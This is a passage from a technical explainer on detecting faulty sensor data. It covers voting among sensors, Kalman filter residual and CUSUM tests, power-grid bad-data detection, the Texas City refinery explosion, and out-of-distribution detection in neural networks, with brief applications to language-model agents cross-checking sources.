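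This was the only known case of the flaw affecting a flight in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB found that this rate was within the certification limit for a failure of such severity. According to a separate ATSB notice (2011), Airbus's repair kept the average of sensors 1 and 2 but removed the 1.2-second hold. Airbus also added checks that reject a unit whose angle oscillates or is inconsistent over time, so repeated short spikes can now cause a unit to be rejected.

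### Agreement without independence

Voting can't correct an error that most of the sensors share. When Airbus designed the A330's logic, it knew that if two sensors were wrong by similar amounts, the computers would reject the correct one. It judged simultaneous failures extremely improbable, but their probability depends on how independent the sensors are.

Voting also can't detect when every sensor measures the wrong quantity. At Three Mile Island, three accurate gauges on the pressurizer would all have shown its water level rising while the reactor was losing water.

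The same limits apply when a language-model agent checks a fact in several documents. Suppose each document has a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If three documents err independently, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If all three copied one press release, they always agree, and they are wrong 10% of the time. The agent should therefore trace each document to its origin and count origins instead of documents. If it can't trace them, it should not treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

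Comparing answers from several language models can fail in a similar way, because models trained on much the same text may have learned the same mistake, and models given the same retrieved page can all repeat its error. Asking one model five times averages out some of the random variation in its answers, but doesn't correct an error it makes consistently. Learned world models trained on the same data can also make the same wrong prediction. Reading the original record or running a calculation is often a better check than asking another model.

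A designer can measure how independent two models' errors are by testing both on questions with known answers. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of the questions. If both are wrong on 6%, the second model is wrong on 60% of the questions the first gets wrong. The designer should also count how often they give the same wrong answer, since comparing their answers can't reveal those errors.

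## Comparing a reading with what a model predicts

An agent with only one sensor for a quantity can still check the readings if it knows how the quantity should behave. After 90 minutes of filling at 1 cm a minute, the tank in the opening example should stand at about 290 cm. If the sensor then shows 240 cm, the reading conflicts with the prediction, much as it might conflict with a second sensor. Few faults would affect both the sensor and the prediction. A jammed float, for example, does not change how fast the pumps run.

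### Limits on a single signal

The simplest predictions are limits on what a signal can do. A range check rejects impossible values, such as 350 cm in a tank 300 cm deep. A rate-of-change check rejects jumps that the pumps could not produce, and a flat-line check flags a signal that has barely changed for a set time. The US Integrated Ocean Observing System's manual for sea temperature and salinity measurements, IOOS (2020), requires the range check and strongly recommends the other two.

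A level sensor stuck at 240 cm passes the range check, and it passes the rate-of-change check because its reading doesn't change. Only the flat-line check catches it. While the tank fills, six identical readings a minute apart are strong evidence of a fault. If the display rounds to steps of 10 cm, the check needs more time, because a healthy sensor would show the same number for about ten minutes.

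A sensor that loses 0.2 cm a minute passes all three checks. Its readings still rise and jitter within the normal range, so the agent has to compare them with the level it expects at that moment.

### Predict, compare, correct

The residual is the difference between a reading and the value predicted for it. The usual way to calculate it is the Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with each new reading according to how uncertain each of them is. For a single quantity, the filter keeps an estimate m and the variance V of its error. Each minute it does the following:

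1. **Predict.** It adds the expected rise u to the last estimate, giving p = m + u. The rise is not perfectly steady, so the variance grows to W = V + Q, where Q is the variance of the random changes in the rise.
2. **Compare.** It subtracts the prediction from the reading x to get the residual r = x − p. If the sensor's random error has variance R, the residual should have variance S = W + R.
3. **Correct.** It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading, to p + Kr. The gain K = W/S is the fraction of the residual that it accepts. The variance falls to (1 − K)W.

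For the tank, u is 1 cm and R is 1 cm². If Q is 0.5 cm², the filter settles at V = 0.5 cm², W = 1 cm² and S = 2 cm², with a gain of 0.5. If the last estimate was 239 cm and the sensor now reads 241.2 cm, the prediction is 240 cm, the residual is 1.2 cm, and the new estimate is 240.6 cm.

With many sensors and quantities, matrices replace these numbers, and a reading can correct quantities that its sensor doesn't measure. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, the guide to an open-source drone autopilot, explains that a position reading from satellite navigation can also correct the estimates of velocity, angles and gyroscope bias, because the filter tracks how their errors are related. A bad position reading can therefore corrupt those estimates too.

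To test a residual, the agent divides its square by its expected variance:

test value = r²/S.

If the sensor and the model are both sound and their errors are normally distributed, this value follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. It then averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time, so 3.84 is a common threshold. In the example above, the value is 1.44/2 = 0.72. The agent can calculate it while running because it doesn't require the true level, a point that *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) makes about the residual test in general.

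Autopilots apply a similar test in flight. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* describes a ratio for each sensor, and the filter rejects the sensor's data when that ratio exceeds 1. Ratios below 0.3 are typical with good sensors.

### A stuck sensor that never sets off the alarm

Now suppose the level sensor sticks at 240 cm when the filter's estimate is also 240 cm. The last column of the table is for a second test, explained below.

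| Minutes since sticking | True level (cm) | Prediction (cm) | Residual (cm) | Test value | Corrected estimate (cm) | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 241.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 240.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 242 | 241.5 | −1.5 | 1.1 | 240.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 244 | 241.9 | −1.9 | 1.8 | 240.9 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 246 | 242.0 | −2.0 | 1.9 | 241.0 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 248 | 242.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 241.0 | 5.9 |
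| 60 | 300 | 242.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 241.0 | Far above 5 |

The residual settles at −2 cm. From then on, each prediction raises the estimate by 1 cm and each correction lowers it by half the residual, also 1 cm, so the estimate stays at 241 cm. The test value settles at 2, well below the threshold of 3.84, and the tank overflows without an alarm.

In the opening section, an agent that knew the correct level each minute noticed the same fault within two to four minutes. The filter does worse because it corrects its prediction with the faulty reading and then uses that prediction to check the next one. Lowering the threshold to 2 would be impractical because about one healthy reading in six exceeds 2. Even at 3.84, a healthy sensor sets off a false alarm every 20 minutes on average.

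In general, the residual of a stuck sensor settles at −u/K, so a lower gain makes the fault easier to detect. If the designer assumes a steadier inflow and sets Q to 0.05 cm², the gain falls to 0.2 and the residual approaches −5 cm. The test value passes 3.84 in the third minute. But this filter is slower to follow a real change in the inflow and may raise an alarm when one occurs.

Estimating a state accurately and detecting faults are different goals. With the right settings and normally distributed noise, a Kalman filter gives the most accurate estimate available from the readings. But *On the optimality of Kalman Filter for Fault Detection* (2023) identifies several situations in which it isn't the best choice for detecting faults, judged by how many faults it detects and how many false alarms it raises.

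Another remedy is to run several filters that don't all use the suspect sensor. PX4, another open-source autopilot, can run one filter for each combination of motion sensor and compass, so two of each make four filters. It then selects the filter whose predictions best match its own sensor readings. According to PX4's documentation, this can reveal stuck sensors and sudden changes in bias. A single filter, the default, is protected against lost data but not against seriously inaccurate data.

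### Adding up small deviations

The residuals of the stuck sensor are individually unremarkable, but they are all negative. A healthy sensor's residuals vary around zero and largely cancel out. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, uses this difference. It first divides each residual by its expected standard deviation, √S, to get a standardized residual s. For readings that are too low, it then updates a running total C:

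C = max(0, previous C − s − 0.5).

The alarm sounds when C exceeds 5. A matching total tracks readings that are too high. The 0.5 is an allowance that makes the total fall back towards zero when nothing is wrong. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, explains that designers generally set the allowance to half the shift they want to detect quickly, so an allowance of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

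For the tank, the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41 cm, so a residual of −2 cm is −1.41 in standardized units. Each such residual adds 0.91 to the total. The total grows more slowly at first, is just below 5 in the seventh minute, and passes 5 in the eighth. The true level is then 248 cm, which leaves 52 minutes before the tank overflows. In practice, the alarm may come a minute or so earlier or later, depending on the random error in the value at which the sensor stuck.

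Adding readings together helps an agent detect a constant shift because the shift grows faster than the random noise. If every reading is half a standard deviation too low, 16 readings add up to a shortfall of 8 standard deviations. Their random errors typically add up to only 4, half the shortfall, because independent errors partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of the number of readings.

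The average run length is the average number of readings before an alarm. The figures below, published by the statistics software company JMP, compare the cumulative sum with a three-sigma chart, which raises an alarm when a single reading is more than three standard deviations from its expected value.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Readings to an alarm, three-sigma chart | Readings to an alarm, cumulative sum |
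|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 0.75 | 82 | 17 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |

The cumulative sum detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast and raises fewer false alarms. Detection takes about 10 readings, because each reading after the shift adds an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the total has to reach 5.

The cumulative sum loses its advantage when a fault is sudden and large. After a shift of three standard deviations, half of all readings fall outside the three-sigma limit, so the chart needs two readings on average. The cumulative sum gains about 2.5 per reading and usually needs two or three readings. An agent can run both tests if it can tolerate the false alarms from both.

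Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, according to a standard approximation, and delays detection of a one-standard-deviation shift by only about two readings. This is a good tradeoff for a tank when there is an hour to respond, but it may not be for an aircraft whose control software reacts within seconds.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, use a version for many sensors at once. It accumulates the combined squared test value instead of the signed residual, so it needs no assumption about the direction of the fault. With *n* measurements, this value averages *n* when the sensors are healthy, so the allowance must exceed *n* or the total will climb to the threshold even without a fault.

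### Finding a bad meter in a power grid

In a power grid, Kirchhoff's laws relate the voltages and power flows across the network at any given moment, so operators can check meters in different places against one another even if no two measure the same thing. They use these relationships in state estimation, which finds the voltages that best fit all the measurements.

The usual method is weighted least squares. It chooses the state that minimizes the sum of

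(measured value − value implied by the state)²/σ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of that meter's error. Dividing by σ² gives accurate meters more weight, as *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation* (2026) sets out. The differences left over at the best fit are the residuals.

Suppose line A brings 100 megawatts (MW) into a substation, and lines B and C carry out 60 MW and 40 MW. Ignoring losses, the flow on A must equal the sum of the flows on B and C, so there are only two unknowns. Each meter's error normally has a standard deviation of 2 MW, but the meter on C is faulty and reads 52 MW. For simplicity, assume the other meters are exactly right.

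| Meters available | Best fit | Residuals (MW) | What the operator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C | B 60, C 52 | 0, 0 | Nothing seems wrong |
| A, B, C | B 56, C 48 | −4, 4, 4 | Some meter is wrong, but it could be any of the three |
| A, B, C and a second meter on C | B 57.6, C 44.8 | −2.4, 2.4, 7.2, −4.8 | The first meter on C is the most likely culprit |

A chi-square test detects that something is wrong. It adds up the squared residuals, each divided by σ², and compares the total with a threshold that depends on the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns, as described in *Topology-Transferable Detection of Deep-Learning False Data Injection Attacks Through Residual-Energy Separation* (2026). With all four meters, the total is 21.6, which is above the 5% threshold of 5.99 for two spare measurements.

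To find the faulty meter, the estimator divides each residual by the standard deviation expected for that residual. This is smaller than the meter's own 2 MW because the fit partly follows every reading. The resulting normalized residuals have sizes of 1.9 for A and B, 4.6 for the faulty meter on C and 3.1 for the healthy meter on C. A common rule treats anything above 3 as suspect, which would wrongly flag the healthy meter. The procedure in *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) therefore removes only the measurement with the largest normalized residual and runs the estimation again. In the example, the remaining three meters then agree perfectly.

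The same paper describes estimating the error and subtracting it as an alternative to removal. On C, the 7.2 MW residual is 60% of the meter's error, so the estimated error is 12 MW and the corrected reading is 40 MW.

One bad measurement in a power grid can distort the estimates for nearby nodes. *Modelling Power Network* (2017) shows a simulated case in which a gross error in the power injected at one node significantly changed the estimates for three neighbouring nodes.

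The first row of the table shows why redundancy is essential. With meters only on B and C, the estimator needs both readings to determine the two flows, so it can match any reading from C exactly, and the residual is zero. Engineers call such a measurement critical. *Computing Critical k-tuples in Power Networks* (2012) defines it as one whose loss would leave part of the state impossible to determine, and points out that a residual test cannot show whether its meter is faulty. A more sensitive threshold doesn't help, because the residual contains no evidence of the error, and detecting it requires another measurement.

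Some measurements are nearly critical. If a meter's position or accuracy gives it a strong influence on the fit, only a small part of its error appears in its own residual. *Measurement placement in electric power transmission and distribution grids* (2021), a review, warns that weighted least squares, which most commercial grid-management systems use, is vulnerable to such "leverage" measurements. It recommends placing enough other meters nearby.

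Errors that agree with each other are harder still to identify, so a common cause defeats this comparison just as it defeats a majority vote among sensors. If both meters on C read 52 MW, perhaps because a technician entered the same wrong scale factor for each, the largest normalized residuals belong to the healthy meters on A and B. Removing either one leaves three meters that agree perfectly on a flow of 52 MW.

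### Texas City: a level that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a 170-foot distillation tower had pumped flammable liquid into it for over three hours without removing any, while the level reading slowly fell. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the true level from plant data.

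| Time | Level reading | Height it represented | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

These readings would have passed the three simple checks. They stayed within the instrument's range, changed slowly and kept moving.

The instrument covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom of the tower. It measured how strongly the liquid buoyed up a submerged body, which depends on the liquid's depth and density. Once the liquid covered the body completely, the reading depended on density alone. The furnace was heating the liquid, which made it less dense, so the reading fell. In the investigators' tests, the instrument would have shown 78% when fully covered by liquid at 300°F, which matches the reading just before the tower overflowed. The instrument's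 data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid, and nobody had updated it.

The falling reading also matched what the operator at the control board expected, because the level usually dropped as the tower warmed up. A separate high-level alarm should have sounded when the level reached about the height of a 78% reading, but it was broken, and the operator took its silence as confirmation of the falling reading. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been unreadable for years because of dark residue.

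Comparing inflow with outflow would have exposed the error. At 10:10 a.m., the instruments showed about 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. The outflow figure was also wrong, because the outlet valve was closed and probably nothing was leaving, but even so the readings implied a gain of 15,900 barrels a day. According to the Board's reconstruction, the level rose from roughly 13 feet to 67 feet in the first 85 minutes, or 38 feet an hour. A gain of 15,900 barrels a day therefore corresponds to about 30 feet an hour, enough to cover the instrument's whole span in ten minutes.

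The balance could not have shown whether the level reading or a flow reading was wrong, and liquid filling pipes elsewhere in the unit would have made it less exact. But that liquid could not plausibly account for 30 feet an hour, so the disagreement would have justified stopping the feed whichever reading was wrong.

The control system did not calculate the balance between inflow and outflow, which it showed on separate screens. At about 12:42 p.m. the board operator became concerned that no heavy liquid was leaving the tower and began to open the outlet valve. Outflow started at 12:59 and soon exceeded the inflow. But the hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed, which made the contents expand and begin to boil. Liquid spilled over the top at 1:14, and the vapour exploded six minutes later.

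The refinery industry had already had a warning in 1994, when operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a tower for several hours while its outlet was shut. British regulators recommended that control systems show an overview of the process and, where appropriate, a summary of the material balance. Also in 1994, another tower in the Texas City unit overfilled while its level reading stayed at 91% for 24 hours, which a flat-line check might have caught.

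The U.S. Chemical Safety Board places much of the blame on BP's management. Operators had reported the level instrument as faulty before the restart, but supervisors decided there was too little time to repair it. A calculated balance would have given the operators a warning that did not depend on that instrument, though it would not have fixed the management failures.

In a balance, errors in the flow readings accumulate. A 2% error in the inflow at Texas City would have shifted the predicted level by about 9 inches an hour. That is small compared with an error of 100 feet, but after a week the prediction would be useless unless someone reset it from a reliable level reading. A level sensor may have a fixed error, but its random errors don't build up over time, so the two methods work best together.

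### Drift, wrong models and feedback

Slow drift is hard to detect because the filter keeps adapting to it. If the tank's sensor loses 0.2 cm a minute, the residual of the original filter settles at −0.4 cm, or about 0.28 standard deviations. The squared test's average is barely higher than for a healthy sensor. The cumulative sum's allowance of 0.5 is larger than the shift, so its total rises only through chance runs of low readings. The alarm takes about two hours on average, but the tank is full after 100 minutes. A smaller allowance would make the test more sensitive to drift, but the threshold would have to be higher to avoid extra false alarms.

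A constant bias shows up in the residuals only at first. If the sensor starts reading 3 cm too high, the average residual is 3 cm in the first minute, 1.5 cm in the second and 0.75 cm in the third. After a few more minutes, the filter's estimate is also 3 cm too high, and the residuals look normal again.

Rejecting suspicious readings delays this process but does not always prevent it. If the bias is 5 cm and the filter ignores every reading whose test value exceeds 3.84, it initially relies on predictions alone, and its uncertainty grows each minute. After about ten minutes, a difference of 5 cm no longer exceeds the test threshold, so the filter accepts the reading and moves its estimate most of the way towards it.

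Detecting drift or bias requires a reference that does not share the error. The pressure sensor that a drone uses to measure height drifts with the weather and the sensor's temperature, so the PX4 autopilot estimates the sensor's bias by comparing its readings with satellite height measurements. Satellite data can also be wrong, and PX4 cannot automatically detect this at startup because it has no earlier estimate to compare the data with. A residual test can therefore detect faulty readings only if the initial estimate was roughly correct.

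The model can also be wrong. If the tank's inflow rises from 1 to 1.6 cm a minute but the filter's model still uses the old rate, the residuals average 1.2 cm even though the sensor is working correctly. The cumulative sum raises an alarm after about a quarter of an hour. The filter with the lower gain reacts more strongly, because its residual settles at 3 cm and its test value at about 8. The alarm is useful because the tank will fill sooner than planned, but an agent that responds by ignoring the sensor discards its only correct information. The agent needs further evidence to tell whether the sensor or the world has changed.

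Wrong assumptions about the noise have a similar effect. *Weak in the NEES?* (2018) explains that if test values stay too high on average, the filter is overconfident, meaning it underestimates its own errors. Designers can check recorded data for this before relying on the alarms. They should be careful about raising Q until the alarms stop, because this also raises the gain and makes the filter follow a faulty sensor more closely.

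A power grid's model includes which lines are connected. Lecture notes from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, list a correct layout as a "strong assumption" of state estimation. An error in the layout affects many residuals at once, and slides by the engineer Kekatos describe such errors as easy to detect but hard to identify. MISO had this kind of error before the 2003 blackout, when its estimator treated a disconnected line as in service.

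Feedback control can hide a fault from anyone who watches only the controlled quantity. Suppose customers draw water from a tank all day and a controller adjusts the inflow to keep the level at 250 cm. Over 24 hours, the sensor drifts until it reads 10 cm too low. Each time the reading dips, the controller adds a little water, so the reading stays near 250 cm while the true level climbs to 260 cm. The controller also hides a leak, because it replaces the lost water. A flat-line check becomes less useful too, since good control should produce a steady reading.

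Either fault shows up in the flows instead of the level. With the leak, the inlet valve stays further open than the customers' demand requires. With the drifting sensor, the extra inflow averages only 0.007 cm a minute, far too little to notice in a minute's data, but over the day the total inflow exceeds the total outflow by 10 cm of water. A monitor can find either fault only if it also records the controller's commands and the flows, and if the flow meters' errors are too small to hide the difference.

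## Recognising inputs unlike the training data

A filter can check a tank's level because a simple equation predicts it, but no such equation predicts the picture from a delivery robot's camera. The robot passes each picture to a trained network, which returns an answer whether or not its training data contained anything similar. Researchers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution. The network's answer to such an input may be meaningless, so designers often add a separate detector for such inputs.

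### Why a network can be confident about something new

A classifier computes a number called a logit for each class it knows. It then converts the logits f<sub>c</sub> into probabilities with the softmax function:

p<sub>c</sub> = exp(f<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(f<sub>j</sub>).

A classifier's probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so the network can't output "none of these". It could spread its probability evenly over the classes, but ordinary training doesn't make it do so for unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. If the aeroplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the network may confidently classify it as one of the two.

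Another cause of high confidence on unfamiliar inputs is the arithmetic of networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. As an input moves away from the training data in one direction, it eventually reaches a region where no unit switches on or off any more. From there, each logit changes at a constant rate. If the logit for "cat" rises by 2 per unit of distance and the logit for "dog" by 1, the gap between them grows by 1 per unit. The probability of "cat" is 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5, and 99.995% when it is 10. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that such networks almost always become highly confident far from their training data. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a picture can be from the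 training data, but a classifier trained on cats and dogs can still be highly confident about a picture of an aeroplane within those limits.

### Scoring how familiar an input is

Most detectors leave the network unchanged and calculate a score s(x) for each input x. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector raises an alarm.

The simplest score is the highest class probability, max<sub>c</sub> p<sub>c</sub>. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that this probability tends to be lower for misclassified inputs and inputs unlike the training data than for correctly classified inputs, and established it as the standard for comparison.

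Softmax discards the overall size of the logits. Logits of 8 and 3 give a highest probability of 99.3%, and so do logits of 3 and −2. The energy score, which dates from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps this information by using

s(x) = log Σ<sub>c</sub> exp(f<sub>c</sub>),

which is about 8 for the first pair and 3 for the second. (Energy is strictly the negative of this number.) The score helps if familiar inputs produce larger logits, which is common but not guaranteed.

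Other detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers z that its last hidden layer produces. The Mahalanobis score, from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), measures the distance to the nearest class:

s(x) = −min<sub>c</sub> (z − μ<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ<sub>c</sub>).

Here μ<sub>c</sub> is the average feature list for class c, and the matrix Σ describes how features vary within classes. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference divided by the variance, like the test value for a Kalman filter's residual. A difference of 5 gives a distance of 25 if the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 if it is 10.

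This score assumes that each class forms a roughly elliptical cluster. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) avoids this assumption. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an input by −‖z − z<sub>(k)</sub>‖, the negative distance to the k-th nearest training example.

According to Li and colleagues, several papers, including *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), found that generative models can give unfamiliar inputs a higher likelihood than familiar ones. This can happen even though these models estimate the probability density p(x) of the training data, which seems to offer a more direct test.

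The densest point of a distribution need not resemble its typical samples. Suppose a model treats a picture as 1,000 independent, normally distributed values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A uniform grey picture, with every value at 0, has the highest density. Its log-density is about 500 above that of a typical training picture, yet the model would almost never generate it. A test that rejects only low-density inputs would therefore accept plain grey pictures from a broken camera.

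### Two measures and what they hide

Researchers usually report two measures. The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen normal input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen foreign one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. FPR@95 is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold lets 95% of normal inputs through. FPR stands for false positive rate, and "positive" here means normal. In the terms used for the tank, FPR@95 is the rate of missed detections when the false-alarm rate is 5%.

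*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported cutting FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3%, but harder tests have since produced much worse figures. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures that human labellers had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes in a standard photograph set, such as a small striped fish labelled as an electric ray. They combined eight classifiers trained on the standard classes with 21 detectors, and the best combination still missed 64.4% of the pictures. The test is deliberately difficult, because these pictures had already misled people.

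Detection results depend heavily on how similar the foreign inputs are to the training data. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a detector that missed about 1% of pictures from outside its subject area but 81% of unfamiliar pictures within it. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers predictions of the properties of materials, every detector that worked without foreign examples had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Results also depend on how the underlying network was trained. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 networks with the same design but different training, and found that a network's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well detectors worked on it.

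A detector can have a high AUROC and a low false-alarm rate and still be useless, because neither measure depends on how rare faults are. Suppose one camera frame in 10,000 is faulty, and a detector catches 95% of faulty frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the scores of healthy and faulty frames are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUROC is 0.99. In a million frames, it catches 95 of the 100 faulty ones and raises 49,995 false alarms, so only about 0.2% of its alarms are right. At ten frames a second, it would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

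A stricter threshold helps only partly. With the same distributions, allowing one false alarm per 10,000 healthy frames would reduce the detection rate to about one-third, and three-quarters of the alarms would still be false. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that, for robots, an alarm is useful only if it comes while an effective response is still possible and if acting is worthwhile, given the consequences and how common failures are.

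### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The agent can instead wait until several consecutive frames set off the detector. The table is based on the assumptions that errors on different frames are independent and that faults last much longer than the wait.

| Consecutive alarms required | Faulty frames flagged, per million frames | Healthy frames flagged, per million frames | Share of flags that are right |
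|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 90 | 2,500 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 86 | 125 | 41% |
| 4 | 81 | 6 | 93% |

An agent that requires four alarms still detects a lasting fault quickly, in four or five frames on average, or about half a second. But it would miss any fault shorter than four frames, and brief spikes like those on Qantas flight 72 can do serious damage.

Errors on consecutive frames are not independent, because the frames look much the same. If low sun causes a false alarm on one frame, it will probably cause another on the next. Suppose 5% of healthy frames cause false alarms, and each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. Four in a row then occur on 0.05 × 0.8³ = 2.6% of healthy frames, or about 25,600 per million, and only 0.3% of the flags are right. Misses are also correlated, because a fault that looks ordinary in one frame tends to look ordinary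 in the next. Designers should therefore count false alarms per hour in recordings of normal operation instead of multiplying the rates for single frames.

### What a detector cannot learn from normal data

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, score a detector by its risk,

R = (1 − α)R<sub>in</sub> + αR<sub>out</sub>,

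where R<sub>in</sub> and R<sub>out</sub> are its average losses on normal and foreign inputs, and α is the share of foreign inputs, which the designer doesn't know. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk as the examples increase. It must do this for every combination of normal and foreign inputs under consideration.

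Fang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a detector trained only on normal inputs can't always learn the best rule for rejecting foreign ones when the two overlap. For example, a picture of an empty road could come from a working camera or from one that froze on an empty road. The best rule is to accept such pictures if one in 10,000 comes from a frozen camera, and to reject them if nearly all do. The training pictures all come from working cameras, so the detector can't learn from them which rule is right.

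Detection isn't always learnable, even when normal and foreign inputs don't overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that infinitely many arrangements of the two kinds are consistent with any finite set of training examples, so an empty space between two examples could belong to either. But they prove that detection becomes learnable if a known minimum distance separates the two kinds, because everything within that distance of a training example must then be normal. A limit on how abruptly the probability density can change is also enough, provided that the two kinds don't overlap.

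Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data often have such helpful properties. Fang and colleagues find that a detector can learn to recognise unfamiliar images when they clearly differ from normal ones in content and style. However, they conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

Li and colleagues make a different objection, that common detectors don't measure whether an input came from a different source than the training data. A low class probability means the network doesn't clearly favour one known class, and a large feature distance means its internal representation of the input is unusual. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis score could detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task didn't require features that separate dogs from cats.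 The opposite error occurs with ordinary photographs that contain several objects. The network spreads probability across those objects, so a detector treats the photograph as if it came from a different source.

They also tested common remedies. Training a network to be unsure about a set of foreign examples improved detection on most tests but reduced accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar pictures. Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled those in the test. Larger networks did better, but even the largest lacked some of the features needed to separate foreign pictures from normal ones.

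In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) accepts this argument but adds that some failures come from faulty benchmarks. One detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The supposedly foreign class was one of the classes in the training data, so the detector was right to score it as familiar. After Balachandran removed the class from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. The corrected tests still supported the main criticism. A classifier trained on labelled foreign examples usually separated them well, and no detector without such examples matched it.

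Li and colleagues extend their objection to generative models, because an input with a low probability under the model doesn't necessarily come from outside the training distribution. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, defend a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under two models. Suppose normal readings have mean 0, faulty ones have mean 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Readings of 2 and −2 are equally improbable for a healthy sensor. But 2 is about 7 times as probable under the fault as under normal operation, while −2 is about 400 times less probable. The ratio is therefore the right measure, but calculating it requires a model of the fault.

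*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) evaluates mistakes on familiar inputs together with inputs unlike the training data. This suits an agent that mainly needs to know whether it can rely on the network's answer, but it doesn't cover cases where the input itself is false.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can do the reverse of what the agent needs. If a camera freezes on an ordinary street, the detector accepts the wrong picture because it is in-distribution. It rejects an accurate picture of a lorry lying across the road because that scene is out-of-distribution. The high water level and low pressure at Three Mile Island were a similarly unfamiliar combination, yet both readings were accurate.

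*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) shows how detection fails when inputs still resemble the training data. When the inputs stayed the same but their relation to the correct answers changed, every score calculated from the inputs alone, including disagreement between two models, had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, no better than chance. The same methods scored at least 0.982 when the change was visible in the inputs.

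The table applies this distinction to the faults from the opening section. It assumes a detector that examines one camera frame at a time. The last column gives predictions based on how the scores work, not measured results.

| Fault | Camera example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck value | The picture freezes on an ordinary street | Missed |
| Constant bias | A knock turns the camera by two degrees | Usually missed |
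| Sensor drift | Dirt slowly builds up on the lens | Missed at first, caught once the picture is badly blurred |
| Excess noise | Coloured speckles cover the picture | Usually caught |
| Dropout | Software fills the gap with a black frame | Usually caught, unless the training data include dark frames |
| Delay | The picture is five seconds old | Missed |
| Correct reading of the wrong quantity | The left camera's picture arrives labelled as the right camera's | Usually missed |

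A detector can catch more sensor faults if it receives other signals and a short history along with the current reading. An unchanging camera image is normal when a robot is parked but unusual when its wheels are turning. If that combination was absent from the training data, the detector can flag the frozen camera.

An alarm doesn't identify the problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that standard detectors separated several kinds of unfamiliar images from normal ones, but gave the different kinds similar scores. An alarm alone is therefore a poor reason to shut off a camera. Updating the detector with recent unlabelled data creates a related problem, because a gradual change in normal inputs can look identical to the arrival of unfamiliar inputs that resemble them (*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

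### A monitor on a humanoid robot

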